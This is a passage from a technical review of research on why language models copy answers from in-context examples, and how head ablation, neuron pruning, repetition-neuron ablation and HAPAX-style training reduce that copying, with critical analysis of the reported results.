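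Ablating the token-copying heads could lower the overlap score without fixing the kettle reply. The model might tell the customer who had paid twice that "we will send you a new one tomorrow", which avoids the example's wording but still doesn't offer her a refund. Concept-copying heads could carry over the wrong promise in new words, and removing those as well would damage the model's ability to handle synonyms and translation.

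Lowering the factors might also make the shop's model worse at copying order numbers. These are close to nonsense strings for a language model, and Feucht and colleagues' models could no longer copy such strings once the token-copying heads were removed. Because rescaling happens while the model runs, an operator with access to the network could lower the factors for free-form replies and return them to 1 for anything that needs exact quotation. But a single reply often needs both, such as an apology in new words and the order number exactly as the customer typed it.

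## Experiments that prune neurons linked to copying

Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, has 1,024 attention heads but 458,752 feed-forward neurons. Editing neurons therefore allows much finer changes than editing heads, and it might reduce unwanted copying without making a model worse at copying order numbers. Ali and colleagues looked for neurons that push a model towards the answers in its examples and pruned them by permanently setting their weights to zero. In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) switched off neurons that become more active when a model gets stuck repeating its own text. This repetition is a different fault from copying an example, but they compared neurons with induction heads in the same model, which makes the harm from each edit clearer.

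### The vowel-counting prompts

To find the neurons, Ali and colleagues needed prompts on which a model tends to copy and is always wrong when it does. They generated 400 vowel-counting prompts, each with two example words and a query word. The words come from a dictionary and have one to eight vowels. The three words in a prompt always have different vowel counts, so the prompts form a target-excluded test. The researchers used 300 prompts to score neurons and the other 100 to decide how many to prune.

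The researchers suspected that the same few neurons cause copying in every task, so they chose a puzzle unrelated to the tasks they wanted to improve. If they are right, people can prune these neurons without collecting labelled data for their own task.

The scoring concentrates on prompts where the model gave one of the two example answers. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that such errors can have causes other than copying, and their figures suggest that these other causes could be common. A model that guessed evenly among the seven wrong counts would match one of the example answers 29% of the time, and real guesses would probably match more often because they would cluster on common counts such as 2 and 3. In the experiments, 38% of the errors by OPT-1.3B (an open model with 1.3 billion parameters) and 50% of those by Llama-3-8B matched an example answer. The evidence for copying is much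 stronger with a single example. Even guessing across the wrong counts would then match the example's answer 14% of the time, but 95% of OPT-1.3B's errors matched it.

### How the attribution score works

Integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan published in 2017, estimates how much each feature of an input contributed to a model's output. It starts from a neutral baseline $\tilde x$, often all zeros, and moves to the real input $x$ in small steps. At each step, it measures the gradient, which is how fast the output $f$ changes as feature $i$ changes. The feature's score is the average gradient multiplied by the distance the feature has moved:

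$$\text{IG}_i=(x_i-\tilde x_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(\tilde x+\alpha(x-\tilde x)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The average matters because the gradient at a single point can be misleading. Once a probability is close to 100%, further changes in any feature barely affect it, even changes in the feature that raised it that high.

Ali and colleagues treat a neuron as the feature. They raise neuron $j$ from zero to its normal value $\hat w_j$ in 20 steps and follow the gap between the probability of each example's answer, $y_i$, and that of the true answer, $y^*$:

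$$\text{IG}(w_j,p)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat w_j\int_0^1\frac{\partial\,\big|P(y_i\mid\alpha\hat w_j,p)-P(y^*\mid\alpha\hat w_j,p)\big|}{\partial w_j}\,d\alpha$$

where $p$ is the prompt and $n$ is its number of examples. The integral looks forbidding, but only one neuron moves, and adding up all the small changes in a quantity just gives its total change. If $g_i$ is the gap for example $i$, the score (apart from the error of using 20 steps) is

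$$\text{IG}(w_j,p)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\big|g_i^{\text{on}}\big|-\big|g_i^{\text{off}}\big|\Big)$$

Because of the absolute value, a neuron gets a high score for widening the gap in probability between the true answer and the copied ones, whichever is more probable. Without the absolute value, a high score would mean that the neuron moves probability from the true answer to the copied ones.

Suppose the model wrongly answers 2 to the prompt with Dolphin 2, Beautiful 5 and Octopus. With a certain neuron off, it gives 2 a probability of 40%, 3 (the true answer) 30% and 5 5%. With the neuron on, these become 50%, 20% and 5%, so the neuron clearly favours copying. The gap between 2 and the true answer widens from 10 points to 30, which adds 20 to the score. The answer 5 is less likely than the true answer, and the gap between them narrows from 25 points to 15, which subtracts 10. The total is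 10, while the signed version would give 30.

Using the absolute value of the gap can give a score of zero to a neuron that reverses which answer leads. Suppose the true answer leads by 20 points with the neuron off, and the copied answer leads by 20 with it on. The gap is the same size in both cases, so the neuron scores zero for that copied answer, although it caused the copying error by itself. Single neurons rarely have such a large effect. When the copied answer is the one the model actually gave, it usually leads however active the neuron is, so the absolute value changes nothing. The absolute value mainly matters for the other example's answer.

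Ali and colleagues next rescale each neuron's scores and average them over the set $D$ of scoring prompts:

$$R(w_j)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{k=1}^{|D|}\frac{\text{IG}(w_j,p_k)-m_{\min}}{m_{\max}-m_{\min}}$$

Here $m_{\min}$ and $m_{\max}$ are the neuron's own lowest and highest scores across the prompts. Taken literally, this formula discards both the size and the sign of a neuron's effect. A neuron with scores of 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and 0 on four prompts gets an $R$ of 0.75, while one with much larger effects, scoring 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, gets only 0.375. A neuron that narrows the gap every time, with scores of −0.1, −0.1, −0.1 and −0.4, also gets 0.75. A high $R$ therefore indicates that a neuron's effect is usually near the top of its own range, but doesn't show that the neuron causes copying.

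The rescaling helped in practice. The formula alone doesn't show that these are copying neurons, so any evidence for that has to come from the effects of pruning them.

### Choosing what to prune

Within each layer, Ali and colleagues tried pruning the highest-scoring 1% of neurons, then 2%, and so on up to 10%. They kept the combination of layer and percentage that gave the best accuracy on the 100 validation prompts. A layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons, so in a model of that size they would prune between about 143 and 1,434 neurons. They kept the same neurons pruned for every other task.

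The search selected 7% of the neurons in layer 14 of OPT-1.3B and 5% of those in the first layer of GPT-2 Small. Ali and colleagues list the settings for ten models, and the search selected the first layer in five of them. Two of those five are Mamba models, which have no attention heads, so the method doesn't depend on the usual transformer architecture.

The validation step selects which layer to prune based on accuracy alone. If pruning some layer made a model better at counting vowels for a reason unrelated to copying, the search would be just as likely to select that layer.

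### Accuracy before and after pruning

Ali and colleagues tested the pruned models on 18 tasks with one to four examples in the prompt. Seven of the tasks are algorithmic (change a letter to lowercase, give the largest number in a list), five are linguistic (turn "go" into "went") and six rely on factual knowledge (name a country's capital). The largest improvement was in OPT-1.3B, whose accuracy on the lowercase task with two examples rose from 24% to 83%.

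That result is far from typical. For the same model with two examples, the median improvement across the 18 tasks was 3.5 points. The linguistic tasks gained 9 points on average, while the knowledge tasks gained only about 1, presumably because pruning can't supply a fact, such as a capital city, that the model hasn't learned. Few scores fell, and none by more than 4 points. In GPT-2 Medium, for example, accuracy at giving the last item in a list dropped from 66% to 62% with one example.

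To check that the choice of neurons matters, Ali and colleagues pruned the same percentage of neurons at random. They also tried leaving out the rescaling step. Accuracy in per cent with one example in the prompt:

| Model and task | Intact | Pruned | Pruned, no rescaling | Random pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-350M, antonyms | 20 | 29 | 22 | 20 |
| GPT-2 Small, antonyms | 6 | 19 | 15 | 8 |
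| Bloom-560M, antonyms | 57 | 61 | 59 | 57 |
| OPT-350M, uppercase | 24 | 51 | 37 | 23 |
| GPT-2 Small, uppercase | 24 | 53 | 45 | 34 |
| Bloom-560M, uppercase | 76 | 81 | 78 | 76 |

Random pruning usually had no effect, so the scores carry useful information. The exception is GPT-2 Small on the uppercase task, where random pruning raised accuracy by 10 points, about a third of the improvement from targeted pruning. The comparison also somewhat favors targeted pruning, because the targeted version was the best from a search over every layer and ten pruning rates, and Ali and colleagues don't report a similar search for random pruning. A stricter control would prune random neurons in each layer at each rate and use the version that did best on the validation prompts for the comparison.

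They also fine-tuned three small models on the vowel task instead of pruning them, using several training settings. Accuracy on the linguistic tasks stayed flat or fell slightly, so practice at counting vowels doesn't explain the gains from pruning. Pruning helped OPT-1.3B by about the same amount before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests.

The gains are much smaller in larger models. A further test also added a task description to the prompt, such as an instruction to convert verbs from the present tense to the gerund. These are average accuracies on four linguistic tasks, in per cent:

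| Model and method | 1 example | 2 examples | 3 examples | 4 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, intact | 16 | 31 | 32 | 37 |
| with description | 19 | 35 | 37 | 41 |
| pruned | 25 | 44 | 44 | 47 |
| pruned, with description | 27 | 45 | 46 | 50 |
| Llama-3-8B, intact | 68 | 85 | 88 | 89 |
| with description | 70 | 88 | 89 | 90 |
| pruned | 73 | 89 | 90 | 90 |
| pruned, with description | 73 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

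In GPT-2 Small, pruning helps much more than a description, and combining them helps slightly more than pruning alone. In Llama-3-8B, pruning adds 5 points with one example and 1 point with four. With four examples, a one-sentence instruction helps just as much and requires no access to the network. Ali and colleagues regard the two methods as complementary, which the results support more strongly for the small models than for Llama-3-8B.

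Pruning also helped less as prompts included more examples. The pruned versions of Bloom-560M and OPT-350M still outperformed the unpruned models on the linguistic tasks in tests with up to 64 examples, but most of Bloom-560M's improvement came with 20 or fewer.

### Whether the models copied less

The clearest evidence of reduced copying comes from three tasks (lowercase, plurals and gerunds) in GPT-2 Small, Bloom-560M and OPT-1.3B, for which Ali and colleagues plot copying errors alongside total errors. Most errors before pruning were copying errors, and both copying errors and total errors fell after pruning. The 59-point jump on the lowercase task is one of these cases, so less copying probably accounts for much of it.

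For a larger model, they report copying errors as a share of all errors. The task is object counting from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult test questions, and a typical item mentions a car and a toaster and asks how many objects there are. In Llama-3-8B, the share fell as follows:

| Copying errors as a share of all errors | 1 example | 2 examples | 3 examples | 4 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
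| Intact | 10% | 16% | 19% | 24% |
| Pruned | 4% | 10% | 12% | 15% |

The share of errors due to copying can fall even if the model copies as often as before. If a model makes 100 errors and 24 are copying errors, the share is 24%. If damage to the model adds 60 errors of other kinds, the share drops to 15%. That probably didn't happen here, because Ali and colleagues also report higher accuracy on this task after pruning. Since the model made fewer errors and a smaller share of them were due to copying, the number of copying errors must have fallen too.

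How much the intact model copied is less certain. A model that miscounts objects will often give a small number, and the more examples the prompt contains, the more likely that number is to match the answer in one of them. Chance matches would produce a rise like the one from 10% to 24% in the intact model, and there is no baseline for how often a guess would match. Even if every match was a true copy, at least three-quarters of Llama-3-8B's errors on this task had some other cause.

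### What the pruned neurons do

Ali and colleagues believe that these neurons provide a shortcut that a model takes when it is uncertain, which stops it from working out the rule. Several of their results fit this account, but some suggest that the neurons do something broader than copying.

ICLEval, a benchmark of in-context learning, includes tasks in which the model has to copy text exactly. After pruning, scores on these tasks rose slightly in all three Llama models that Ali and colleagues tested. Llama-3-8B went from 57% to 59% on unstructured text and from 87% to 89% on structured text. If pruning had removed the mechanisms for copying, these scores should have dropped. The rise is encouraging for anyone who wants to keep useful copying, but it also means that a gain in accuracy after pruning need not come from less copying.

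Ali and colleagues also tested the effect of pruning on task vectors. A task vector is an internal vector that a model computes from a prompt with examples, and inserting it into a separate run can partly replace the examples. They compared how well the model performed with vectors from intact and pruned models. The vectors from pruned models gave better accuracy on plurals and capitals in OPT-2.7B and Bloom-560M, with similar results for two more models and tasks. The prompt in the run that produces the answer contains no examples, so attention heads have no sample answer to look up. The improvement must therefore come at least partly from how the model represents the task. This supports the idea that the neurons interfere with learning the rule, though it doesn't show that they do so by promoting copying.

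Ali and colleagues also examined how the pruned neurons relate to induction heads. They took the 2% of heads with the highest induction scores and used integrated gradients to measure each head's contribution to the output on 100 linguistic prompts. After pruning, the average attribution of these heads rose slightly, from 0.121 to 0.129 in Llama 2 and from 0.162 to 0.171 in Llama 3. It should have fallen if the neurons simply passed on what the heads produce. For the 2% of heads with the lowest induction scores, the average rose from 0.110 to 0.113 in Llama 2 and stayed at 0.145 in Llama 3.

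These differences are small, and the measure barely separates the strongest induction heads from the weakest, so this is weak evidence. The choice of layer is better evidence. An induction circuit spans at least two layers, but the pruned neurons in OPT-350M, GPT-2 Small and Bloom-1.1B are in the first, so they can't be relaying the output of induction heads. They might change the information that the heads later compare, or affect the answer in a way unrelated to induction.

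It is also unclear whether there is one general set of copying neurons. Ali and colleagues repeated the search using antonyms, and then the languages that famous people speak, instead of vowel counting. In OPT-1.3B with two examples, average accuracy on the linguistic tasks rose from 30% to 42% with vowel counting, 35% with languages and 32% with antonyms. They don't report how many neurons the three searches had in common. A large overlap would be good evidence for a shared mechanism, while a small one would suggest that removing many different sets of neurons can have a similar effect.

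### What pruning costs

Pruning raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by less than 1.5% in nine of the ten models that Ali and colleagues tested. In the tenth, Llama-3-8B, perplexity rose from 5.184 to 5.819, or 12%. They describe the trade-off as favourable overall, but Llama-3-8B also gained the least on the linguistic tasks. One extra point of accuracy with four examples does not justify a 12% rise in perplexity, especially when a task description achieves the same gain without that side effect.

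Other measures for Llama-3-8B hardly changed. Its scores in the four subject groups of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, changed by 0.3 points or less. The smallest models' scores were also stable, but they were already close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so they had little room to fall.

RULER is the most relevant test for order numbers because it measures whether a model can find specific items in a long text and reproduce them. When Ali and colleagues ran it on Llama-3.1-Instruct, pruning lowered the average score from 98.4% to 98.2%. The largest drop was at 128,000 tokens, from 92.6% to 92.1%. Removing token-copying heads was much more harmful, leaving models unable to copy nonsense strings.

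They also compared pruned and intact Llama 2 on half of the AlpacaEval 2 test set, where another model judges free-form replies. The pruned version won 51.5% of the time. Pruning therefore doesn't seem to have made its ordinary writing worse, but those prompts don't test whether a model reuses sentences from a sample reply.

When Ali and colleagues tested copying or accuracy with examples, even the longest answers were generally short, such as "CFA Franc (XOF)" for Benin's currency. Bloom-560M's accuracy on the currency task rose from 12% to 15% with two examples. Extending the search to whole sentences would be difficult, because the score depends on the probability of a known correct answer, and a customer's complaint has many acceptable replies. One could compare the borrowed clause with a good reply written by a person, but the score would then depend on which reply that person wrote.

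### Neurons that respond to repetition

Doan and colleagues studied neurons found by a simpler search, described in *Repetition Neurons* (Hiraoka and Inui, 2024). Hiraoka and Inui had four open models generate text from random openings, always choosing the most likely next token, which often produces loops. They kept 1,000 texts per model in which the same ten-token sequence occurred three times at equal intervals within 100 tokens.

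For each neuron $n$, they took its average activation over the 30 tokens before the loop began, $a_n$, and over the 30 tokens after, $\bar a_n$. The loop begins where the repeated sequence appears for the second time. The neuron's score is the difference:

$$\Delta_n=\bar a_n-a_n$$

The neurons with the highest scores are the repetition neurons. They are most common in the last layer, with a smaller cluster in the middle layers. Their activity grows with each repetition.

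This method takes much less computation than integrated gradients, but a neuron could be active during a loop without helping to cause it. Hiraoka and Inui therefore set the top neurons to zero from the start of the loop in 100 new texts per model. The number of texts with repetition fell by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings, and switching off random neurons reduced repetition less. In one text, Gemma-2B had been listing parts of a house and got stuck repeating "The driveway?" With 600 repetition neurons off, it stopped listing and wrote a normal paragraph about what people like in their homes. Most of the loops remained, however, so these neurons can be only part of the cause.

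### Middle layers against late layers

Doan and colleagues applied this search to Llama-3.1-8B and tested how turning the neurons off affects in-context learning. They used versions of Crosbie and Shutova's tasks, which label sequences "Foo" if they follow a pattern and "Bar" otherwise. They set 250 repetition neurons to zero in either the early layers (the first fifth), the middle layers (40% to 60% of the way through) or the late layers (the last fifth). For comparison, they ablated the 31 heads (the top 3%) with the highest prefix-matching scores.

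They measured recall, the share of pattern sequences that the model correctly labels "Foo". With ten examples in the prompt, recall changed by this many percentage points:

| Task | Middle neurons | Late neurons | Top 3% of heads | Random 3% of heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition (X H X H) | −3.8 | −43.4 | −76.7 | −2.5 |
| Recursion (V D D D) | −2.2 | −55.9 | −77.1 | −2.9 |
| Centre-embedding (X B V B X) | −7.0 | −68.0 | −75.4 | −0.2 |
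| Fruit and animal pairs | −1.5 | −38.0 | −53.1 | −2.5 |
| Vegetable and vehicle pairs | −5.2 | −59.3 | −63.2 | −5.1 |

With five examples, the losses were at most 5 points for middle-layer neurons, 36 to 65 for late-layer neurons and 42 to 72 for heads. Early-layer neurons made almost no difference in either case.

Recall on one label can exaggerate the damage, though, because a model that answered "Bar" to everything would have zero recall on pattern sequences and perfect recall on the rest. Doan and colleagues saw something similar when they ablated the heads. On the repetition task with ten examples, recall on pattern sequences fell by 76.7 points, but recall on the other sequences rose by 14.5. The two groups are the same size, so overall accuracy fell by about 31 points. Across all five tasks, with either five or ten examples, overall accuracy fell by 7 to 31 points.

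Ablating only 1% of the heads produced the opposite bias. On the repetition task, recall on pattern sequences hardly changed, while recall on sequences with no pattern fell by 44 points. Someone who tested only pattern sequences would conclude that the first ten heads don't matter and the next 21 are essential. At least part of the change was in which label the model preferred. Switching off repetition neurons also made the model better at recognising sequences with no pattern, so the losses in the late-layer column probably overstate the damage as well.

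Ablating middle-layer neurons does little harm to the model, and Doan and colleagues tested whether it also reduces repetition. They let the model write 100 texts that normally fall into loops and ablated components at the point where each loop began. Ablating late-layer neurons cut the number of repetitive texts by up to 40%. Ablating middle-layer neurons cut it too, though they show that reduction only in a graph. Ablating the top 3% of heads caused a sharp drop, but removing more heads brought some repetition back, and removing random heads also had some effect. They conclude that switching off middle-layer repetition neurons is the best compromise.

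When Doan and colleagues also ablated late-layer neurons and induction heads together, recall on pattern sequences fell by more than 90 points on three of the five tasks. They propose a cascade in which the heads detect a pattern and then activate the neurons, which reproduce it. However, ablating both reduced recall more than ablating either alone, which suggests that each also works partly without the other. In a simple chain, removing either one should cause the full loss.

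### Translation and sentiment

Tasks with real text give a more practical idea of how much pruning harms performance. Doan and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B translate Czech, German and Chinese into English, and scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100. Turning off 250 middle-layer neurons changed BLEU by less than one point in every case. Turning off 250 late-layer neurons lowered it by 5.8 to 12.0 points when the prompt had no examples and by 3.6 to 8.2 points when it had five.

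That damage seems specific to Llama-3.1-8B. When the prompt had no examples, ablating late-layer neurons in Qwen2.5-7B raised BLEU for all three languages, by up to 2.9 points. In Llama-2-13B, no score fell by more than a point. In sentiment labelling with five examples, ablating late-layer neurons lowered Llama-3.1-8B's F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances false positives against misses) from 0.889 to 0.857, while the other two models lost 0.005 or less. The middle layers are therefore the safer choice in these tests, though late-layer neurons do not appear to be essential in every model.

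Doan and colleagues write that the middle-layer edit also reduces repetition in translation, but their measurements for Llama-3.1-8B don't support this. They report the proportion of two-word sequences in a translation that are unique, which should rise if repetition decreases. The proportion fell very slightly in all six comparisons. Most ordinary translations may contain too little repetition for the edit to make a visible difference.

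### Why self-repetition is a different fault

A model in a loop keeps repeating what it has just written, whereas in the kettle reply it copies a clause from the prompt once, though the resulting text can look similar. These ablations switch on only after a loop begins, so they would never switch on in the kettle reply.

Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, show that a model can use different parts to produce the same repeated text. They collected loops that Pythia models produced after ordinary sentences. They also made prompts that contained only the repeated sequence, written out twice, so that the model would continue it as a pattern. Both kinds of prompt led to the same output. In Pythia-1.4B, two attention heads helped to continue the repetition in both settings, but one head that strongly promoted it after ordinary text worked against it in the pattern prompts.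 The model was also much less confident at first when following the pattern.

Repetition neurons were identified only from loops of the first kind, which arise after ordinary text. Mahaut and Franzon therefore give a reason to doubt that switching these neurons off would have the same effect when the prompt encourages copying. However, their pattern prompts are closer to a loop than to a set of examples, because they contain no new query to answer.

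Hiraoka and Inui also increased the activity of repetition neurons while a model was writing normally. In a text about kitchen sinks, Gemma-2B finished its current sentence and then began to repeat sentences from before the intervention. This suggests that at least some of these neurons make a model more likely to reuse earlier text in general, which could include a sample reply. Researchers could settle whether they contribute to copying from samples with a fairly simple experiment, by putting several sample replies in the prompt, switching off the middle-layer repetition neurons from the first word of the answer, and counting how many word sequences the answer shares with the samples.

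## Experiments that train models with less incentive to copy

Ablation and pruning are applied to trained models, so they can show which parts a model needs to perform a task, but not which parts it needed while learning to use examples. This difference matters if function-vector heads start out as induction heads, as Yin and Steinhardt conjectured. Testing the conjecture requires training a model with little incentive to copy from the start of training.

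Şahin and colleagues trained models with less incentive to copy in a paper for the 2026 EMNLP conference on language processing. They call their method HAPAX, after *hapax legomenon*, the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text.

### Leaving repeated sequences out of the loss

A language model learns by predicting each token of a text and adjusting its weights to reduce the loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions were. HAPAX leaves a token out of the loss if that token and the one before it have already appeared together earlier in the text. Writing $x_j$ for the $j$-th token, the omitted positions are

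$$\mathcal M=\{\,j:\ (x_{i-1},x_i)=(x_{j-1},x_j)\ \text{for some}\ i<j\,\}$$

and the loss is the average over the remaining positions $\mathcal U$:

$$\mathcal L=-\frac{1}{|\mathcal U|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal U}\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

In the text "the red kettle leaked so we returned the red kettle", where each word counts as one token, the second "red" follows "the" and the second "kettle" follows "red", just as the first ones did. An induction head would predict these two words correctly, so HAPAX leaves the model's predictions for them out of training, though the model still reads all ten words. The prediction for the second "the" still counts, because "returned the" has not appeared before.

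The rule withholds credit for induction and also penalises it. If the text ended in "the red box", "box" would count, and the loss would penalise a model that had used induction to predict "kettle". The same is true at every position that counts where the current token has appeared before. The token that followed it then must be the wrong prediction now, because otherwise HAPAX would have left the position out. HAPAX therefore trains a model to avoid continuing a repeated pair, which affects how to read its test scores.

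Şahin and colleagues used HAPAX to train a model with one billion parameters on 41.7 billion tokens from the Pile, a large open collection of text, leaving 31.7% of those tokens out of the loss. For comparison, they trained a model with the same design, data and starting weights, but counted every token in the loss.

### How much copying remained

To measure copying, the researchers gave each model 25 random tokens, repeated the first 24, and checked whether it predicted the last one. At the end of training, HAPAX's accuracy was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. The control model, whose training left out the same number of positions at random, shows that the choice of positions caused the drop. After 5,000 of the 19,900 training steps, the ordinary model scored 93.7%, the control 93.5% and HAPAX 13.3%. Unless the ordinary model later became much worse, HAPAX must have become better at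 copying during the rest of training.

Useful copying also declined. Among the extractive tasks where the difference was statistically significant, HAPAX did worse on all but one. The ordinary model correctly gave the first of three listed words 94.9% of the time, compared with 19.1% for HAPAX. It correctly picked out the person named in a sentence 72.0% of the time, compared with 19.9% for HAPAX.

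In a test of longer writing, the models continued 100 openings of 20 tokens each for up to 128 tokens, and GPT-4o-mini rated the continuations for fluency. It rated 84% of the ordinary model's continuations not fluent, and the published samples suggest this is because the model soon starts repeating itself. HAPAX's continuations received the middle rating, "somewhat fluent", much more often. This suggests that HAPAX may help prevent loops, but the prompts contained no worked examples, so the test doesn't measure how much the models reuse examples verbatim.

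### What happened to learning from examples

The main results come from 34 abstractive tasks with five examples in each prompt. In the standard test, 22 tasks showed a significant difference, and HAPAX was better on 13 of them. In the target-excluded test, it was better on 26 of 28. The table shows average accuracy in per cent, with a stricter version of HAPAX in the last column of each half.

| Tasks | Standard: ordinary | Standard: HAPAX | Standard: stricter | Excluded: ordinary | Excluded: HAPAX | Excluded: stricter |
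|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and word length (8) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 15.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 | 19.1 |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 18.3 | 30.3 | 39.9 | 18.3 |
| Factual knowledge (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 10.0 | 12.4 | 21.4 | 12.9 |
| Translation (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 7.9 | 4.3 | 6.1 | 7.9 |
| Whole sentences (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 0.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 | 1.1 |
| All 34 | 20.6 | 19.5 | 10.9 | 15.1 | 22.1 | 12.8 |

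The score of 26 out of 28 makes HAPAX look better than it is. In a training text that lists film reviews, each followed by a colon and the word "positive" or "negative", only the first "positive" and the first "negative" count towards the loss, because every later label repeats a colon-and-label pair that has already appeared. This trains HAPAX to predict a label that the text has not yet used, and the target-excluded test rewards that behaviour.

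The sentiment scores show that HAPAX tends to avoid labels that appear in its prompt. It labelled 17.4% of reviews correctly in the standard test and 36.8% when none of the examples had the right label. A larger version, with 2.8 billion parameters, scored 28.8% and 86.7%. There is no reason to expect a model that judged each review by its content to improve when every example had the wrong label. But because there are only two labels, a model that always gave the one missing from the prompt would score 100% in that test.

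Tasks whose answers rarely repeat give better evidence. For word forms and meanings, excluding the target hardly changes the scores, and HAPAX leads by more than nine points in both tests. It correctly put 78.2% of verbs into the past tense, against 55.3% for the ordinary model, and named 42.3% of capitals, against 29.6%. Accuracy on most tasks also rose when the prompt had five examples instead of one, so the models were using the examples. Part of HAPAX's lead may come from making fewer copying errors, but Şahin and colleagues don't report how many wrong answers matched an example.

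So a model can learn to use examples with much less practice at copying, as long as the task doesn't require it to repeat an answer from the examples. Classification requires such repetition, and HAPAX did badly at it in the standard test. For example, a shop that files complaints under "K1" and "K2" needs a model that will write "K1" again when a new complaint belongs in that category.

### Where heavier masking costs useful learning

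Near-repeats can also teach a model to copy. "National" with a leading space and "National" without one are different tokens, but the ordinary model represents them similarly. The stricter version of HAPAX therefore leaves a position out of the loss if both tokens in the pair closely resemble those in an earlier pair. This removed 52.5% of the tokens, and accuracy at repeating random strings ended 89% below the ordinary model's.

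The extra suppression lowered accuracy. Accuracy on past tenses fell to 38.9%, and on plurals it fell from the ordinary model's 63.9% to 23.4%. In the standard test, the stricter version did better than the ordinary model on only 7 of the 24 tasks with significant differences. In the target-excluded test, it did better on 16 of 26, but its average was still lower. Translation was the exception and improved slightly, from a very low base.

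Şahin and colleagues expected the looser matching to discard useful training signal along with the copying. It's hard to say how much of the damage comes from which tokens they removed rather than how many, because the version with looser matching also had fewer tokens to learn from (19.9 billion, against 28.5 billion for HAPAX), and their random control was matched only to HAPAX.

### Whether induction has to come first

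In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 attention heads scored above 0.8 on prefix matching at some point in training. In HAPAX, only one did, and prefix matching developed gradually rather than in a burst. Many of the HAPAX heads that still found the right position no longer promoted the token they found. Of the ten with the highest prefix-matching scores, six made the correct token less likely, compared with two in the ordinary model. One would expect a loss that penalises continuing repeated pairs to produce such heads.

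Function-vector heads formed anyway, and HAPAX relied on them for abstractive tasks. The two models also started to improve on the target-excluded tasks at about the same time. When the researchers repeated the training from two other sets of random starting weights, both kinds of model stayed below 3% until step 3,000 and then improved together. These results are good evidence against the idea that a burst of induction heads has to come first. They don't show that a model needs no induction, because one strong prefix-matching head remained and HAPAX could still repeat some random strings.

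The results also weaken Olsson and colleagues' timing argument for their hypothesis. When Şahin and colleagues remeasured the token-loss difference at positions where induction could not supply the right token, the abrupt improvement early in training disappeared even in the ordinary model, so most of that improvement seems to have come from copying.

### Attempts to block induction heads directly

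Before settling on HAPAX, Şahin and colleagues tried to stop induction heads from forming. They first added the average prefix-matching score of all the heads to the loss, so that training would lower it. When they computed the score on random strings, the penalty affected attention on those strings, but the model still copied in ordinary text.

They then computed the penalty on the training text itself. This lowered prefix matching on both kinds of text, but the model still learned to repeat random strings. At the second A in a sequence A B C … A, the penalised model attended to C instead of B. C's position can also hold information about B, because a previous-token head can write it there.

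Their other approach was to reset a head to random weights whenever its score passed 0.3. In a model with 160 million parameters, this produced three times as many induction heads as ordinary training. When they also reset the optimiser's record of recent updates to those heads, training stalled and prefix-matching scores rose in every head.

Both attempts probably failed because the text still contained repetition, so copying still reduced the loss and training rebuilt the ability elsewhere in the network. Part of what copying requires is present before training. In another experiment, the researchers took a network with random weights and inserted the output of an early layer from a partly trained model. This output carried information about the previous token, and inserting it raised the highest prefix-matching score in the later, untrained layers from 0.076 to 0.122. The increase is small,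 but the heads that responded most were among the top five for prefix matching in the fully trained model.

This is a problem for any fix aimed at a single component if the model will be trained again. If a developer ablates a few dozen token-copying heads and then fine-tunes the model on ordinary text, other heads might take over the copying. Ablation without further training avoids this kind of compensation, though existing backup heads can still do the copying.

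### Extra practice at copying

*Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* instead gave models more copying to do. The researchers mixed short artificial snippets into the training text of models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. Each snippet was 20 random tokens, a space, and then the same 20 tokens in either the original order (the induction condition) or reverse order (the anti-induction condition). A third condition mixed the two. At first, a snippet came before about half of the ordinary texts, and this share fell steadily to zero by the end of training. All models of a given size had the same computing budget, so the snippets replaced some ordinary text.

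The anti-induction condition trains the model to copy backwards, so it doesn't discourage copying, despite its name. The models hardly learned to do so. The highest backward-copying score for any head was roughly 0.04, on a scale that runs to about 1.

Forward copying practice strengthened induction heads in the two smaller model sizes, where they appeared in earlier layers, but it didn't make the models better at learning from examples. At one billion parameters, the best snippet condition averaged 24.3 on 14 standard benchmarks, compared with 24.2 for ordinary text. On 19 short tasks from Todd and colleagues' collection, the model trained only on ordinary text did best.

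The ablation results matter more for attempts to suppress copying. The researchers removed the 2% of heads in each layer with the highest induction scores and measured the relative drop in accuracy on the 19 short tasks. At one billion parameters, accuracy fell by 19.5% in the model trained on ordinary text, 14.5% after induction practice, 12.9% after anti-induction practice and 8.7% after the mixture. Removing random heads lowered accuracy by at most 4.0%. The researchers suggest that early practice trains several heads that can substitute for one another, so no small group is essential.

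If that's right, the number of heads that must be weakened to reduce copying depends on how repetitive the training text was, so a setting that works in one model may fail in another. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers measured accuracy and did not count copied answers. Several of the 19 tasks also ask for a word from a list in the prompt, so some of the lost accuracy comes from a weaker ability to copy when copying is correct.

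### Giving copying its own output

Another option is to leave the incentive in place and give the model a separate part for copying. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, wanted models that copy better, and they added a second output next to the usual one. The usual output assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. The copy output assigns probabilities to earlier positions in the text, and each position passes its probability to the token that stands there. The model then mixes the two:

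$$p(v)=(1-g_t)\,p_{\text{usual}}(v)+g_t\,p_{\text{copy}}(v),\qquad g_t=c_t(1-s_t)$$

Here $c_t$ is the probability that the usual output gives to a special "copy" token, and $s_t$ is the probability that the copy output gives to a dummy position that stands for "nothing in the text is worth copying." The model learns which tokens to copy by training on the ordinary loss, without labels for copying.

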